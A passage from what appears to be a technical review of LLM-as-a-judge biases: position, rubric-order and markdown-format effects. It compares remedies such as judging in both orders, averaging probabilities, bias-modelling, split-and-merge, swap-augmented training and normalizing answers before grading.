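The paper concludes that the method improves agreement with people only for strongly biased judges. Two of the three most biased judges improved on both datasets, but more biased judges did not always gain more. Gemma-3-12B has the second-largest spread and gained nothing on HANNA, where the much less biased Qwen3.5-27B gained the most.

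Some of the gain may come from averaging rather than from reduced position bias. The control for averaging, ten calls in the usual order, recovered only 8% of the gain, but at temperature zero those calls returned nearly the same score each time, so there was almost nothing to average. Raising the temperature for Qwen3.5-9B left its position bias unchanged but lifted its correlation on HANNA from 0.22 to 0.31, because averages of varied scores are finer than whole numbers.

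Averaging over three orders brought about 70% of the gain from averaging over ten, and five orders brought 87%. These figures are close to what one would expect if each order added an independent error to the score. Averaging $K$ orders would then cut the variance of the error to $1/K$ of its original value, so three orders would remove 67% of the variance and ten would remove 90%. Three orders would therefore give 74% of the reduction from ten, and five would give 89%.

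Three random orders are therefore a reasonable compromise for a judge with a known lean, though they take three calls instead of one. With only three orders, a level may appear in the same place twice, so some of the lean can remain in an individual score. The results for the order of criteria were similar. Balanced orders beat a fixed one in six of twelve comparisons, and random orders came within 0.02 of balanced ones in all twelve.

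Correlation also doesn't measure one benefit of averaging, because a shift that affects all scores equally doesn't change it. A judge that gives every answer half a point too much can correlate perfectly with human scores, but the half point would matter to someone who uses a pass mark. Xu and colleagues did not test the remedy in training, where tripling the number of grading calls would be expensive.

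### Reversed scales and shuffled options

Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) introduced the term rubric order bias in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They listed the score levels from 5 to 1 instead of from 1 to 5, which changed 20% to 24% of GPT-4o's scores across four datasets and 32% to 46% of Qwen3-8B's. Replacing the numbers with letter grades changed 18% to 20% of GPT-4o's scores. They set the temperature to zero but did not repeat the original prompts, so an unknown share of these changes would have happened even with an unchanged prompt.

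They advise against random orders, but they tested scores from a single random order, not the average over several that others recommend. The harm was also less general than they suggest, since GPT-4o's rank correlation with the reference scores rose on three of the four datasets when the order was random.

In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured the noise. They reversed the meaning of the numbers, so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant poor, and converted each score $s$ back to $6 - s$. This changes more than the order, because it breaks the convention that higher is better. They then computed each judge's excess over that noise.

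On SummEval, reversing the order affected Gemma-4-31B more than GPT-5.4, once the variation between repeated runs is taken into account. Gemma gave the same score after reversal 80.8% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 81.9% of the time. When scoring was repeated without reversal, Gemma matched its own scores 97.7% of the time and GPT-5.4 only 86.2%. Reversal therefore lowered agreement by 17 percentage points for Gemma and 4 for GPT-5.4. Across seven judges and five benchmarks, agreement was lower after reversal than on repetition in 34 of 35 cases.

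Averaging the two directions doubles the computation and usually helps a little. The rank correlation with human scores rose in 13 of 14 cases, mostly by 0.02 or less. On benchmarks of answer pairs, where the judge scored each answer separately, accuracy rose in 17 of 21 cases. Kim and colleagues note that averaging makes ties less common, which probably explains part of that improvement.

Typed decision models also receive the score levels as a list of options. Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *More Choices, Fewer Decisions*, gave nine such models the same items with the options in two random orders. The two verdicts agreed on 58% to 78% of items, depending on the model, across six datasets with ordered scales, compared with at least 95.6% for unordered categories. Neighbouring levels of a scale are easy to confuse, and Jev chose the correct level on only 27% of the ordered-scale items,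 so many verdicts were probably close calls.

Shuffling changed average accuracy by less than one point, because gains and losses on individual items cancelled out. The models also used too few of the levels. On the balanced version of one 14-level toxicity scale, Jev put 66% of texts in the lowest level. Shuffling reduced this concentration in all nine models but left much of it in place, so Gao and colleagues conclude that the order of the options explains only part of it.

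### The layout of the grading prompt

Writing the rubric as running prose might help if the list format leads judges to choose by position. Xu and colleagues tried this and four other changes to the prompt, and measured the spread of the position bonuses again.

| Change to the prompt | Spread compared with the ordinary list |
|---|---|
| Same levels in prose | 21% larger |
| Instruction to ignore the order | 1% smaller |
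| Step-by-step check | 8% smaller |
| Second scoring after seeing the score from the usual order | 6% smaller |
| Two worked reference points, one at each end of the scale | 34% smaller |

Prose made the bias worse, and telling the judges to ignore the order had almost no effect. The reference points helped most, perhaps because they give the judge something concrete to compare the answer with, but none of the changes removed the bias. The reference points need only one call per answer, though someone has to write them.

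Layout can also change verdicts when the order stays the same. When Lukassen and colleagues moved the text of their pairwise prompts into separate fields, the median typed decision model changed 4.5% of its verdicts. Asking a separate question for each criterion changed about 5.5%, although this alters more than the layout.

Moving the text into fields changed between 0.8% (Jev) and 10.4% (Solar Decide) of verdicts. Solar changes roughly 5% of its verdicts when the same prompt is sent again, so chance may explain about half of its 10.4%. Clef Flash repeated every verdict on unchanged prompts, but moving the text changed 9.4% of them. A tester who compares two systems should therefore use the same request format throughout. These tests compared pairs of answers, so they don't show how much a single answer's score would change.

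Another approach is to fix the interpretation of the rubric before grading starts. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) presents RULERS, a method in which a language model turns the rubric into a checklist once and the judge uses that checklist unchanged for every text. The judge marks each item as absent, partly present or clearly present and supports its marks with quotations. A statistical model fitted to 200 human-scored examples then converts the marks into a final score.

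The RULERS paper compared the original rubric with a reversed and a paraphrased version on four datasets, using GPT-4o mini as the judge. The text describes reversing the order of the criteria, but the example in the appendix reverses the score levels, so it is unclear which order the test examined. Agreement with human scores stayed relatively stable for RULERS and changed more for methods that read the rubric directly.

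That stability is weaker evidence than a low flip rate, because two versions of a rubric can produce scores that agree equally well with human scores overall and still differ on many individual texts. The final conversion also matches the scores to the human distribution, which would hide a general shift toward higher or lower marks. Fixing the checklist makes the scores easier to reproduce because the judge applies the items in the same order to every text, but any bias caused by that order remains in all the scores.

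## Judging in both orders

If a judge's verdict may depend on the order of two answers, a tester can show it each pair in both orders and combine the results in one of two common ways.

Swap-and-tie combines verdicts:

1. Ask the judge to compare the answers with A first.
2. Ask again with B first, and translate the letters back into answers.
3. If both verdicts name the same answer, that answer wins. Otherwise, record a tie.

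Swap-and-average combines probabilities or scores:

1. Get the judge's probability that A is better, with A first.
2. Get its probability that A is better, with B first.
3. Average the two. A wins if the average is above one half.

If a judge returns only letters, the tester can still average the two orders' results by counting a win as 1, a tie as ½ and a loss as 0. When both calls name a winner, the average is 1, ½ or 0, which is equivalent to swap-and-tie. The two methods differ mainly when the judge also gives probabilities.

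### Why averaging works

Let $d$ be answer A's lead in quality and $b$ a constant bonus for the answer shown first, both in log-odds. The judge prefers A with probability $\sigma(d+b)$ when A comes first and $\sigma(d-b)$ when A comes second. The average is

$$\bar p = \frac{\sigma(d+b) + \sigma(d-b)}{2}$$

The average exceeds one half exactly when $\sigma(d+b) > 1 - \sigma(d-b)$. The right-hand side equals $\sigma(b-d)$, because $1-\sigma(x) = \sigma(-x)$. Since the logistic function is increasing, the condition becomes $d + b > b - d$, which simplifies to $d > 0$. The average therefore favours the better answer, whatever the bonus's size or direction.

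If $d = 0.5$ and $b = 1$, the judge gives A a probability of 0.818 when A comes first and 0.378 when A comes second. Swap-and-tie records a tie because the two verdicts differ. Swap-and-average picks A because the average probability is 0.598.

An unbiased judge would have given A a probability of 0.622. In *DIAL*, a paper on a statistical method for combining LLM judges, Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) prove that averaging probabilities always pulls the result toward one half when there is a position bonus and one answer is better. Averaging log-odds avoids this because the bonus cancels out. Here the log-odds are 1.5 and −0.5, which average to 0.5, the value of $d$. Both methods pick the same winner under this model, but the difference matters when the number is used as a score or a reward.

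With a very strong bonus, the average can be too close to one half to be of much practical use. Claude Haiku 4.5's preference for the second news summary corresponds to $b = -4.7$, and with $d = 0.5$ the average probability would be only 0.505. If the judge returned only letters, a tester would need roughly 900 independent verdicts in each order to distinguish that lead from chance.

### When the bonus depends on the answer

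The bonus can vary between pairs, as it evidently did for Perplexity Decider. Averaging still recovers $d$ for each pair, provided both answers in that pair would gain equally from coming first.

Suppose instead that A would gain $b_A$ from first place and B would gain $b_B$. The average log-odds are then

$$\frac{(d + b_A) + (d - b_B)}{2} = d + \frac{b_A - b_B}{2}$$

If A leads by 0.2 on quality but gains only 0.4 from coming first, while B gains 1.2, A's average margin over the two orders is −0.2 and B wins. Averaging the probabilities instead gives A 0.457, so B still wins.

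The result still doesn't depend on which answer the tester showed first. Over many pairs, the errors cancel out if the extra gain is unrelated to which model wrote the answer. They don't cancel if one model's answers regularly gain more from being shown first, perhaps because they open with a strong summary. The average then includes half of the difference between the two models' gains, which looks like a difference in quality.

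### Swap-and-tie on two benchmarks

Soumik tested swap-and-tie on MT-Bench and on LLMBar, a benchmark in which one answer is clearly better but the other has superficially attractive features. The table shows how often each judge's result matched the reference label.

| Judge | MT-Bench, one order | MT-Bench, both orders | LLMBar, one order | LLMBar, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 83.5% | 76.0% |
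| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 80.0% | 78.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 74.0% | 70.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 66.5% | 60.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 73.4% | 62.3% |

(The paper's text gives somewhat different ranges for the LLMBar losses. In its table they run from 1.5 to 11.1 points.)

Judging in both orders raised every judge's agreement on MT-Bench and lowered it on LLMBar. The main reason is probably how the two benchmarks treat ties. On MT-Bench, people labelled 24% of the pairs as ties, and a judge's tie counted as correct on those pairs. Gemini 2.5 Flash rarely declared a tie when judging in a single order, so the ties added by swapping brought its verdicts closer to the human labels. Claude Sonnet 4 already declared about as many ties as people did, and swapping raised its agreement by less than a point.

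GPT-4o had the largest increase in ties but gained only 1.5 points, so the number of ties doesn't fully explain the gains. Many of its new ties must have been on pairs where people had a clear preference.

Only Gemini 2.5 Flash's gain was statistically significant, and it was no longer significant after correction for the study's 20 comparisons. Flash's result became correct on 31 pairs and incorrect on 12, but it had only 34 more ties. Swap-and-tie can change a first verdict only by turning a win into a tie, so at least nine of the 43 changes must have another cause. The single-order results probably came from a separate run, so some of the gain may be noise.

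### When a tie counts as wrong

In LLMBar, one answer is always labeled the winner, so a tie always counts as wrong. Swap-and-tie is therefore correct only when the judge picks the winner in both orders, and it can't be more accurate than either order alone. Its lower accuracy on LLMBar follows from this scoring rule and doesn't show that the judges assessed the answers any worse.

Suppose a judge always names a winner and compares 100 pairs in both orders.

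| Result | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Correct in both orders | 60 |
| Correct only in the first order | 14 |
| Correct only in the second order | 10 |
| Wrong in both orders | 16 |

The judge is right 74% of the time in the first order and 70% in the second. If ties count as wrong, swap-and-tie scores 60%. If a tie earns half a point, it scores 60 + 24/2 = 72%, which is the average of the two orders. These two scores are equal for any judge that always names a winner, because when its verdicts disagree, one is correct and the other incorrect, which earns half a point under either method.

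A single call with the order chosen at random would also be right 72% of the time on average. The second call therefore doesn't change the expected score under half credit, but it identifies the 24 pairs where the verdict depends on the order.

Whether that information is worth having depends on the cost of a tie. Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, measure the loss as

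$$L_c = P(\text{wrong}) + c\,P(\text{no winner})$$

where a wrong verdict costs 1 and a missing verdict costs $c$. In the example, swap-and-tie replaces 10 wrong and 14 correct first verdicts with 24 ties. It reduces the loss if $24c < 10$, or $c$ is below about 0.42. A tie may be that cheap when a person can review the pair. It is expensive for a system that has to return one of the two answers, because the system still needs some way to choose.

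How ties are scored can change which settings look better. Feng and colleagues had Qwen3.6-27B judge each pair four times, using two prompts in both orders. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 raised the share of pairs with evenly split votes from 19% to 39%. Estimated accuracy fell by 1.9 points when even splits counted as wrong, but rose by 8.0 points when a coin toss decided them. Neither change is clearly different from zero, but the 9.8-point gap between them is clearly different from zero.

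A judge can also produce a tie when one answer is better. In several runs at temperature zero, Feng and colleagues found 929 even splits. In 905 of them, across all four calls, the judge picked whichever answer came first, so most of these ties reflect a position bias that was stronger than the judge's preference between the answers.

### How many verdicts are lost

With swap-and-tie, Claude Sonnet 4 returned no winner on 32.8% of the MT-Bench pairs, although swapping caused only a minority of these ties.

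Soumik also had the judges reason step by step and score five criteria before giving a verdict, again in both orders. With this longer prompt, Claude's ties fell to 12.5% of the pairs, and its agreement with the human labels was 69.5%, compared with 58.8% for swap-and-tie with the short prompt. The longer prompt probably made the verdicts more stable across orders and Claude less inclined to declare ties.

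On LLMBar, however, all five judges did better when they reasoned step by step in a single order than when they used the longer prompt in both orders. Claude scored 87.0% with one call and 78.0% with two. The prompts also differed, so swapping may not account for the whole gap, but the penalty for ties would be enough to explain why two calls did worse.

### Averaging instead of declaring a tie

Lukassen and colleagues tested swap-and-average on typed decision models, which return the probabilities it needs. They used the 439 pairs from their position test.

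| Model | Accuracy, one order | Accuracy, averaged | Change in points (95% interval) | Same verdict in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tev1 4B | 65.6% | 69.5% | +3.8 (0.6 to 7.2) | 75% |
| Solar Decide | 66.7% | 69.0% | +2.4 (−0.6 to 5.4) | 75% |
| Clef Flash | 64.9% | 67.2% | +2.3 (−0.5 to 5.0) | 81% |
| D1 | 75.2% | 77.3% | +2.2 (−0.3 to 4.7) | 87% |
| Clef | 75.2% | 77.0% | +1.8 (−0.7 to 4.6) | 86% |
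| Jev 1.13 | 77.7% | 78.9% | +1.2 (−0.6 to 3.2) | 90% |
| Perplexity Decider | 74.9% | 75.2% | +0.2 (−1.6 to 2.1) | 92% |
| Kev 4B | 64.7% | 64.5% | −0.2 (−3.0 to 2.5) | 81% |

Seven of the eight models improved, although only Tev1's gain is clearly more than chance. The gains are modest because averaging can change the outcome only where the two orders disagree. On those pairs, it picks the answer the model favoured more confidently. Under the simple model with a constant bonus, that is always the better answer, but real models are less regular. Tev1's orders disagreed on a quarter of the pairs, and its gain of 3.8 points implies that averaging picked the better answer on about 65% of them. For Kev, averaging did no better than chance on the pairs where the orders disagreed.

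With the same two calls, swap-and-tie would have left Tev1 without a winner on a quarter of the pairs and correct on only about 53% of them all. Averaging the probabilities across the two orders is therefore better for a tester who has them and needs a winner. Doubling the cost is also easier to accept with typed decision models, because they are much cheaper than LLM judges.

Ordinary LLM judges also produce probabilities for their verdict letters, though not every API returns them. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) compared keeping only the most likely verdict with using the probabilities of all the verdicts. With both methods, they queried both orders and gave half a point for a tie. The table shows accuracy on MT-Bench pairs with unanimous human labels, for judges that explained their verdicts.

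| Judge | Most likely verdict | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.3% | 87.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2% | 80.0% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 51.5% | 75.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 51.5% | 73.5% |

The two judges at 51.5% did hardly better than a judge that always replies "A", which would score 50% under this rule, though their probabilities contained much information about which answer was better. But averaging can't help when that information is misleading. When Prometheus gave no explanation, its accuracy was 43.0% with the most likely verdict and 33.4% with the probabilities.

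### The cost with more than two answers

A set of $N$ answers has $N(N-1)/2$ pairs, so judging every pair in both orders takes $N(N-1)$ calls. Four answers need 12 calls and sixteen need 240. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used sets of 30 answers, and a complete set of verdicts for each took 870 calls per judge.

The problem remains when all the answers go into one prompt, because four answers have 24 possible orders. Four rotations are enough to place each answer in each position once, as with the levels of a rubric, but they don't balance which answer comes directly before which.

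Pointwise scoring avoids the problem with only $N$ calls, but it suits some judges better than others. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o was more accurate on RewardBench when it compared two answers (90.5%) than when it scored them separately (88.0%), with each method at its best settings. Llama 3.1 8B was more accurate with separate scores (79.3%) than with direct comparison (74.2%). For a small judge, scoring answers separately can therefore reduce the number of calls and improve accuracy.

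### Random order

Choosing the order of each pair at random takes one call per pair and keeps the position bonus from systematically favouring one model.

For a win rate, random order is often the better use of a fixed budget. Suppose two models are evenly matched, the judge always names a winner, and a share $f$ of verdicts changes when the answers are swapped. With $n$ calls, a tester can judge $n$ different pairs in random order or $n/2$ pairs in both orders. The variances of the estimated win rate are

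$$\frac{1}{4n} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1-f}{2n}$$

respectively. Judging in both orders is more precise only if $f$ is above one half. With 200 calls and a flip rate of 10%, the standard error is 3.5 percentage points for 200 pairs in random order and 4.7 points for 100 pairs in both orders. New questions add more information than second looks at old ones, unless position decides most of the verdicts.

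This holds only when more pairs are available. If the benchmark has 100 questions and no more, the second order reduces the error.

### A second call only on close pairs

Most flips occur on pairs where the judge's verdict has a low probability, so a tester can save calls by repeating only those pairs in the other order. In an earlier test of Jev that Lukassen and colleagues cite, swapping the answers changed 46% of verdicts with a probability below 0.6, but only 3 of 1,293 with a probability of 0.9 or more. Across most of their own tests of order and other cues, verdicts with a probability below 0.7 made up about a quarter of all verdicts and three fifths of the flips. Repeating only that quarter would add about 25% to the number of calls, while repeating every pair would add 100%.

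Skipping the second call works only if the judge gives probabilities near 50% when its verdict depends on the order. A strong position bonus can push the probability well above that for the worse answer. If B is better by 0.5 but the judge adds 2.5 for first place, it gives A a probability of 88% when A comes first, so no second call is made. A tester should therefore choose the threshold from a sample judged in both orders, and randomise the order of the first call so that the remaining errors don't favour one model.

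Some testers may not need the second call even on close pairs. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, argue that close pairs account for most of a judge's inconsistency, and that a well-calibrated judge will often be inconsistent on them. Such pairs also provide little evidence about which of two models is stronger, so flips on them have a limited effect on a ranking. But every flip matters when the verdict decides which answer a user sees or which answer training rewards.

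### Estimating the order effect

Instead of cancelling the bonus pair by pair, a tester can estimate it from the whole set of verdicts. Cai and colleagues add one term to the Bradley-Terry model. For judge $k$, the log-odds that answer $i$ beats answer $j$ are

$$s_{ki} - s_{kj} + a\,b_k$$

where $s_{ki}$ is the judge's score for $i$, $b_k$ is its bonus for first place, and $a$ is 1 if $i$ comes first and −1 if it comes second.

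The tester can estimate $b_k$, the bonus for being shown first, without showing any pair twice. Suppose a judge compares A with B, B with C, and C with A, with the first-named answer shown first each time. Adding the log-odds that the judge prefers the first answer cancels the answers' scores and leaves $3b_k$. The method fails if the order always follows the groups being compared. If every new model comes first and every baseline second, the tester can't distinguish the bonus from a real advantage of the new models.

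DIAL also uses a limited number of human votes to correct the judges' shared preferences. To test the position term, Cai and colleagues collected more than 410,000 verdicts from 21 LLM judges on three benchmarks. They then took five order-sensitive judges, including Claude Haiku 4.5, and kept verdicts mostly from one order, with only 5% of the comparisons swapped. A model that ignored both the order and the judges' identities became much worse at predicting human votes, while DIAL's predictions remained stable.

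DIAL is a good option for ranking models when a tester already has a large set of unbalanced verdicts, but it is less suited to deciding individual pairs. It assumes that each judge has one constant bonus, so it would find almost nothing to correct in Perplexity Decider, whose order effects cancel out on average. Showing a pair to that judge in both orders still reveals the effect.

### Split-and-merge

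*Split and Merge* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduces PORTIA, which tries to reduce the bias by interleaving the two answers. It cuts each answer into three pieces of similar length at the ends of sentences. The prompt gives the first piece of A, then the first piece of B, then the second piece of A, and so on. PORTIA runs the judge in both orders, once with A's pieces first and once with B's. If the verdicts disagree, it looks for cuts that give matching pieces as many words in common as possible, then runs the judge again in both orders.

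When the judge only had to name the better answer, the share of consistent verdicts rose from 93% to 97% for GPT-4, from 78% to 89% for GPT-3.5 and from 28% to 83% for Claude 2. Part of the gain comes from the second attempt, since a judge that picked answers at random would give consistent verdicts on half the pairs in one attempt and on three quarters in two.

Agreement with people is better evidence, since a second random attempt wouldn't improve the judgments themselves. On 80 questions, agreement with the majority of five people rose from 55% to 64% for GPT-3.5 and from 60% to 65% for GPT-4, a gain of four questions for GPT-4. However, the original procedure failed to return a consistent verdict on more pairs, so extra attempts could have raised agreement too.

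PORTIA also doesn't reduce the number of calls, because it needs two to four for each pair. Coding questions accounted for the largest share of its failures, perhaps because code is hard to follow when it is split into pieces. All of the results come from judges from 2023, and many current judges have much less position bias to remove.

### Training on swapped pairs

Developers can try to prevent position bias when they train a judge instead of correcting for it later. Swap augmentation includes each training pair in both orders and changes the label to match. JudgeLM, one of the fine-tuned judges that Zhou and colleagues tested for format bias, was trained this way.

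The effect on a constant bonus is easy to derive. If A is the preferred answer, the two copies contribute a loss of

$$-\log\sigma(d+b) - \log\sigma(d-b)$$

This sum is smallest at $b = 0$ because $-\log\sigma$ is convex. Any nonzero $b$ that lowers the loss on one copy raises it by more on the other. Randomising the order of each pair has the same effect on average without doubling the data.

After training, the judge needs only one call per pair. But training doesn't guarantee that an individual verdict is independent of the order, as averaging over both orders does. A judge that shows no position bias across its training pairs may still show it on a new kind of task.

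### Format bias remains

None of these methods removes a preference for markdown. Suppose answer A has a formatting bonus $m$ in addition to its lead $d$. The log-odds in the two orders are $d + m + b$ and $d + m - b$. Averaging them cancels the position bonus $b$ and leaves $d + m$, which still includes the formatting bonus.

Soumik measured this with the pairs that gave the same content in markdown and prose. Swap-and-tie changed the signed bias scores by at most 0.06 in either direction, although the scores started as high as +0.76. A judge that picks the markdown version in both orders passes the consistency check, so the procedure records its format bias as a confirmed win for markdown.

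Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini pairs of answers of equal quality and found that it strongly preferred the one in the second position. However, when only one answer had markdown, it chose that answer every time. Judging in both orders would remove the position preference but not the markdown preference.

Xu and colleagues prove that if each answer has its own quality score and appears in only one style, no number of comparisons between the same answers can show how much of an answer's success comes from quality and how much from style. Raising every elaborate answer's quality score and lowering the bonus for elaborate style by the same amount leaves every predicted verdict unchanged. They confirmed the result on 48 sets of verdicts from real judges, where even 26 times as many comparisons provided no information about the size of the bonus. The verdicts became informative only when the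 same content appeared in two styles.

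## Normalizing the format before grading

Format normalization converts all answers to one format before the grader reads them, whereas judging in both orders leaves the markup in place. Soumik recommends either normalizing or telling the judge to ignore formatting, but tested neither.

### One answer, three treatments

Suppose someone asks where to keep 1,000 euros for ten years, and a model gives this answer, shown here as raw markdown:

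````text
### Two ways to save

- Fixed account
  - No withdrawals
- Easy-access account

| Account | Rate | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 5% | 1,629 |
| Easy-access | 3% | 1,344 |

```python
for start in (1000, 2000):
    print(start * 1.05**10)
```
````

The hash marks make a heading, the indentation puts "No withdrawals" under the fixed account, the vertical bars draw a table, and the backticks enclose a short Python program. In Python, a double asterisk means "to the power of", so the program prints what 1,000 and 2,000 euros grow to at 5%.

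The lightest treatment is to clean the whitespace. A program deletes spaces at the ends of lines, reduces several blank lines to one and makes the line-break characters uniform. This would remove stray blank lines like those in the RAND harness, but it changes nothing visible in the savings answer and leaves all the markup. The program must keep the spaces at the start of a line, because without them "No withdrawals" becomes a separate item in the list and the Python code no longer runs.

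Stripping markdown by rule goes further. A simple program that deletes hash marks, list markers, indentation, vertical bars, backticks and double asterisks returns this:

```text
Two ways to save

Fixed account
No withdrawals
Easy-access account

Account Rate After 10 years
Fixed 5% 1,629
Easy-access 3% 1,344

for start in (1000, 2000):
print(start * 1.0510)
```

"No withdrawals" is now between two account names and could apply to either. The small table is still readable, but one with empty cells would not be, because the values would shift into the wrong columns. The code has lost its indentation and its power sign. If the program had removed only the asterisks, the code would still run, but it would print 1,051 and 2,102 instead of about 1,629 and 3,258. A judge could then mark down a correct answer for an error that the normalizer introduced.

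A better program identifies which characters are markup before deleting any, and it leaves code blocks unchanged. *MDEval* (2025), a benchmark of how well models use markdown, compares answers as HTML because markdown has several dialects, which makes searching for it with text patterns error-prone.

Even careful rules can affect some sources more than others. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) applied a fixed set of clean-up rules to scientific abstracts. The rules changed 46.2% of the abstracts that language models had rewritten, but only 17.1% of those written by people. They also turned superscript digits into ordinary ones, which is harmless for detecting AI writing but would turn 10² into 102 in a mathematics answer.

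The third treatment has a language model rewrite every answer in one house style. If the style is plain prose, the savings answer might become:

> A fixed account pays 5% a year and turns 1,000 euros into 1,629 after ten years, but it doesn't allow withdrawals. An easy-access account pays 3%, which gives 1,344, and lets you take money out at any time.

This reads much better than the stripped version, and the condition is attached to the right account again. But the code is missing, and the rewriting model has added the last clause. The claim that the easy-access account allows withdrawals at any time wasn't in the original, and the judge may credit the answer for it.

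*RealMath-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of students' exam solutions, includes a prompt for this kind of rewriting. The prompt tells the model to keep every error and omission, and it leaves out the exam question so that the model is less likely to solve the problem itself. But it also tells the model to replace vague expressions with precise mathematical language, which may remove vagueness that a grader should penalize. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024) used a model to rewrite human and model-generated research ideas in one style before human experts reviewed them. The paper acknowledges that this rewriting could change the content.

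The common format can also be markdown or a form with fixed fields, instead of plain text. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), which used GPT-4o to mark answers to a Polish legal exam, converted all the answers to markdown. This keeps tables and lists intact but makes only the file format uniform, so an answer written without headings still has none. *SGHA* (2026) put research proposals from several systems into a form with fixed fields, such as "motivation" and "evaluation plan". If a system had supplied nothing for a field, it stayed empty, so the judge could still see the omission. A form like this suits proposals, which mostly have the same parts, better than answers to everyday questions.

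### Checking the normalizer and counting the calls

A working normalizer $N$ gives the same output for the formatted and plain versions of an answer:

$$N(y_{\text{markdown}}) = N(y_{\text{plain}})$$

If the two outputs are identical, the grader receives the same text twice and can't have a format bias on that pair.

Whether a normalizer passes depends on how the tester made the plain version. Rule-based stripping passes when the plain version is the markdown version with its symbols deleted, as in *SteerRM*. It fails on the bulleted and prose versions of the bread answer, because the stripped list keeps its line breaks. These still show that the answer was a list, so a judge biased toward list structure rather than markdown symbols can still favor it. Nobody appears to have measured how much of the preference for markdown remains after stripping. The test set should therefore include some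 plain versions written as prose.

A program that returned empty text for every answer would also pass the check, so some pairs should differ in content. If the tester changes 1,629 to 1,692 in one version of the savings answer, the two normalized outputs must still differ.

Two rewrites by a language model will rarely match word for word, so the tester can instead have the judge compare them in both orders and compute the signed bias score, which should be close to zero. *RM-Bench* (2024) has ready-made pairs for this test, each with a detailed answer in markdown and the same answer after GPT-4o removed the markdown.

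People should also check that the rewriting has not made answers better or worse. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) checked this in two ways after editing answers to hide which model wrote them. Human raters found the original and edited versions equal in quality on 500 examples. The edited answers were also shown to judges that had written neither answer in the pair. Those judges' preferences shifted much less than those of judges comparing their own answers, which suggests that the edits did little damage.

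Cleaning whitespace and stripping markdown by rule need no model calls. Rewriting with a model takes one call per answer, however many comparisons follow. For 16 answers, that adds 16 calls to the 240 needed to judge every pair in both orders. In pointwise scoring, rewriting doubles the number of calls, and the added call often takes more compute than the judging call because the model has to write out the whole answer, while a judge may return only a number. In training, every sampled answer would need a rewrite.

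### What the few trials found

No published study appears to have measured an LLM judge's or reward model's preference for markdown before and after normalization. If normalization makes two versions of an answer identical, the preference measured afterward would be zero by construction. A more useful test would measure whether verdicts on real answers from different models agree better with people's choices when the text is normalized.

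*Turning Bias into Bugs* (2026) tests normalization most directly. It uses ordinary answers and versions that a model embellished in several ways, including markdown, emoji and extra length. Another model then rewrites all the answers to remove stylistic elements before the judge scores them.

| Prompts | Answers | Average score before | Average score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | Ordinary | 6.35 | 6.29 |
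| AlpacaEval | Embellished | 8.55 | 6.67 |
| ArenaHard | Ordinary | 6.09 | 5.45 |
| ArenaHard | Embellished | 8.50 | 5.51 |

The rewriting reduced the embellished answers' advantage from 2.20 points to 0.38 on AlpacaEval and from 2.41 to 0.06 on ArenaHard. So a model can remove most of the effect of presentation, although the figures don't show how much of that effect came from markdown.

The ordinary answers also lost 0.64 points on ArenaHard, which has the more complex prompts. The rewriting may have damaged their content or removed structure that made them easier to follow. Or their original formatting may have inflated their scores, in which case the lower score is more accurate. The scores alone don't show which explanation is right. The researchers warn that rewriting every answer is costly, can distort normal answers and suits some tasks better than others.

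*RealMath-Eval* tested whether untidy presentation explains why judges misgrade students' work. The researchers took 72 solutions that Gemini 3 Pro had scored at least two points too high or too low, and had a model rewrite them in textbook style with typeset formulas and numbered steps. Afterward, 64 of the 72 scores were still off by at least two points, and only two were exactly right. Some of the improvement may be chance, because regrading the worst cases unchanged would probably also bring a few scores closer to correct. Presentation therefore explains little of this judge's error, and normalization is unlikely to make a judge accurate on material it can't interpret correctly.

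Mahbub and Feng's results suggest that removing one cue can strengthen another. They studied judges that preferred their own wrong answers to another model's correct ones. Replacing two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms reduced this preference. They then had the judge paraphrase the other model's answer, so that both answers were in its style, and the preference grew. They attribute the increase to the judge choosing the answer whose conclusion it shared once style no longer distinguished them. Only one answer was paraphrased, so the result may not carry over to a house style applied to both. Using different models for rewriting and judging is still a sensible precaution.

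### Tasks that require a format

If a user asks for a table, stripping the table makes a compliant answer look like one that ignored the request. The same problem arises when a rubric has a criterion for organization. In both cases, the tester has to check the format on the original answer and grade the content on the normalized one.

*GISA* (2026), a benchmark for AI search assistants, asks for results as a tab-separated table in a code block. A program extracts the table, removes spaces, asterisks and currency symbols from the cells, does the same to the reference answer, and then compares the two. If the code block is missing, the program processes the whole reply instead, so a correct answer can still earn credit. A benchmark that also measured whether models follow formatting instructions would need to record the missing code block as a separate failure.

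### Telling the judge to ignore formatting

Warning the judge about format bias takes almost no extra work and leaves the answer intact. Yin and colleagues tested a warning on their pairs of correct plain solutions and incorrect formatted ones. The prompt described the tendency to favor typeset formulas, step headers and boxed answers, and instructed the judge not to penalize poor presentation. They also tested a longer procedure in which the judge critiques its first verdict for format bias and then decides again. The table shows how often each judge chose the correct solution.

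| Judge | Standard prompt | Told to ignore formatting | Critique and second verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.6% | 96.8% | 98.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 94.6% | 97.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 91.2% | 90.8% | 95.6% |

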